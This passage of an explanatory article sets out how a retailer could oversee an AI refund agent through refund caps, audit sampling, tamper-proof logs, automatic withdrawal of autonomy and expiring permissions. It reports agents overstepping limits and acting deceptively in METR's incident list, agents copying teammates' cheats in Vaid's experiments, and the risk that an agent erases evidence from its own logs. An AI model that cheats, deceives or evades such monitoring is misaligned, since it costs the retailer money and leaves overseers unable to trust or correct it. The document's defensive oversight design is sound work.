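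Under the general cap of 100 evenly spaced refunds an hour, a faulty agent could pay out 60 refunds of $500 in the 36 minutes before staff stop it. If the retailer fails to recover 30% of the money, it loses $9,000, or more than three years of savings. A separate cap of eight such refunds an hour, evenly spaced, would reduce this to five refunds and a loss of $750. That leaves $250 of the retailer's $1,000 limit for any smaller refunds affected by the same fault. The clean record justifies the higher approval limit only if the retailer also adds this separate cap.

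The number of refunds checked matters more than the percentage. If the agent's error rate rises to 1%, careful auditors must check about 300 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they check 5% of the 40 refunds a day, that takes 150 working days, during which the agent makes about 60 errors worth $12,000. Checking 25% reduces this to 30 working days and about 12 errors worth $2,400, and costs only $4 a day more.

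Sampling works only if the agent's records show what it did, so the refund agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which agents both overstepped their limits and acted deceptively, and in five they took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be less likely to appear on such a list.

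#### Moving down

Raising an agent's autonomy should require the owner's signature, but lowering it should be automatic. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. After a false alarm, the retailer would go back to approving 40 refunds a day, which costs $20. Even one wrong refund sent while waiting for a meeting could cost more.

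Some errors, such as paying a refund into a stranger's bank account, should lead the retailer to withdraw the agent's autonomy immediately. But if every small error did, an agent with an error rate of just 0.1% would lose its autonomy about every 25 working days. The retailer could instead wait for two errors in a batch of 100 audited refunds. An agent with a 0.1% error rate would reach that threshold in about one batch in 200, while an agent whose error rate had risen to 2% would reach it in about 60% of batches.

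Stopping the agent isn't always enough, because other agents may copy what it did. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work. If one refund agent finds a way around the policy, the retailer should remove the example from any notes the agents share and restart those that have read it. Labeling the example "rejected" may not stop the others from copying it.

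The agent also shouldn't regain its autonomy just because a few days have passed without incident. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days after the alert of 5 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. Before giving the refund agent more autonomy again, the retailer should find out what caused the error, fix it, and run the agent on the cases that went wrong. The repaired agent is a new version, so the retailer should also start a new record of its performance.

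#### Letting permission expire

The agent's record may stop applying without anyone noticing, since suppliers update models and customers change their behaviour without telling the retailer. An expiry date forces someone to check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend timers on any authority that one agent passes to another, and the retailer can also set one on the authority it gives the agent. If the owner does nothing within 90 days, the limit returns to $100.

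To renew it, she would look at the sampled refunds, the near misses and the results of the planted errors. Ninety days include about 64 working days, so checking ten refunds a day gives her about 640 results. If none is wrong, she can be confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, which by itself supports a limit of only about $200. She can add the earlier 1,500 refunds and keep the limit at $500 only if the model, the instructions, the tools and the kinds of claim have not changed.
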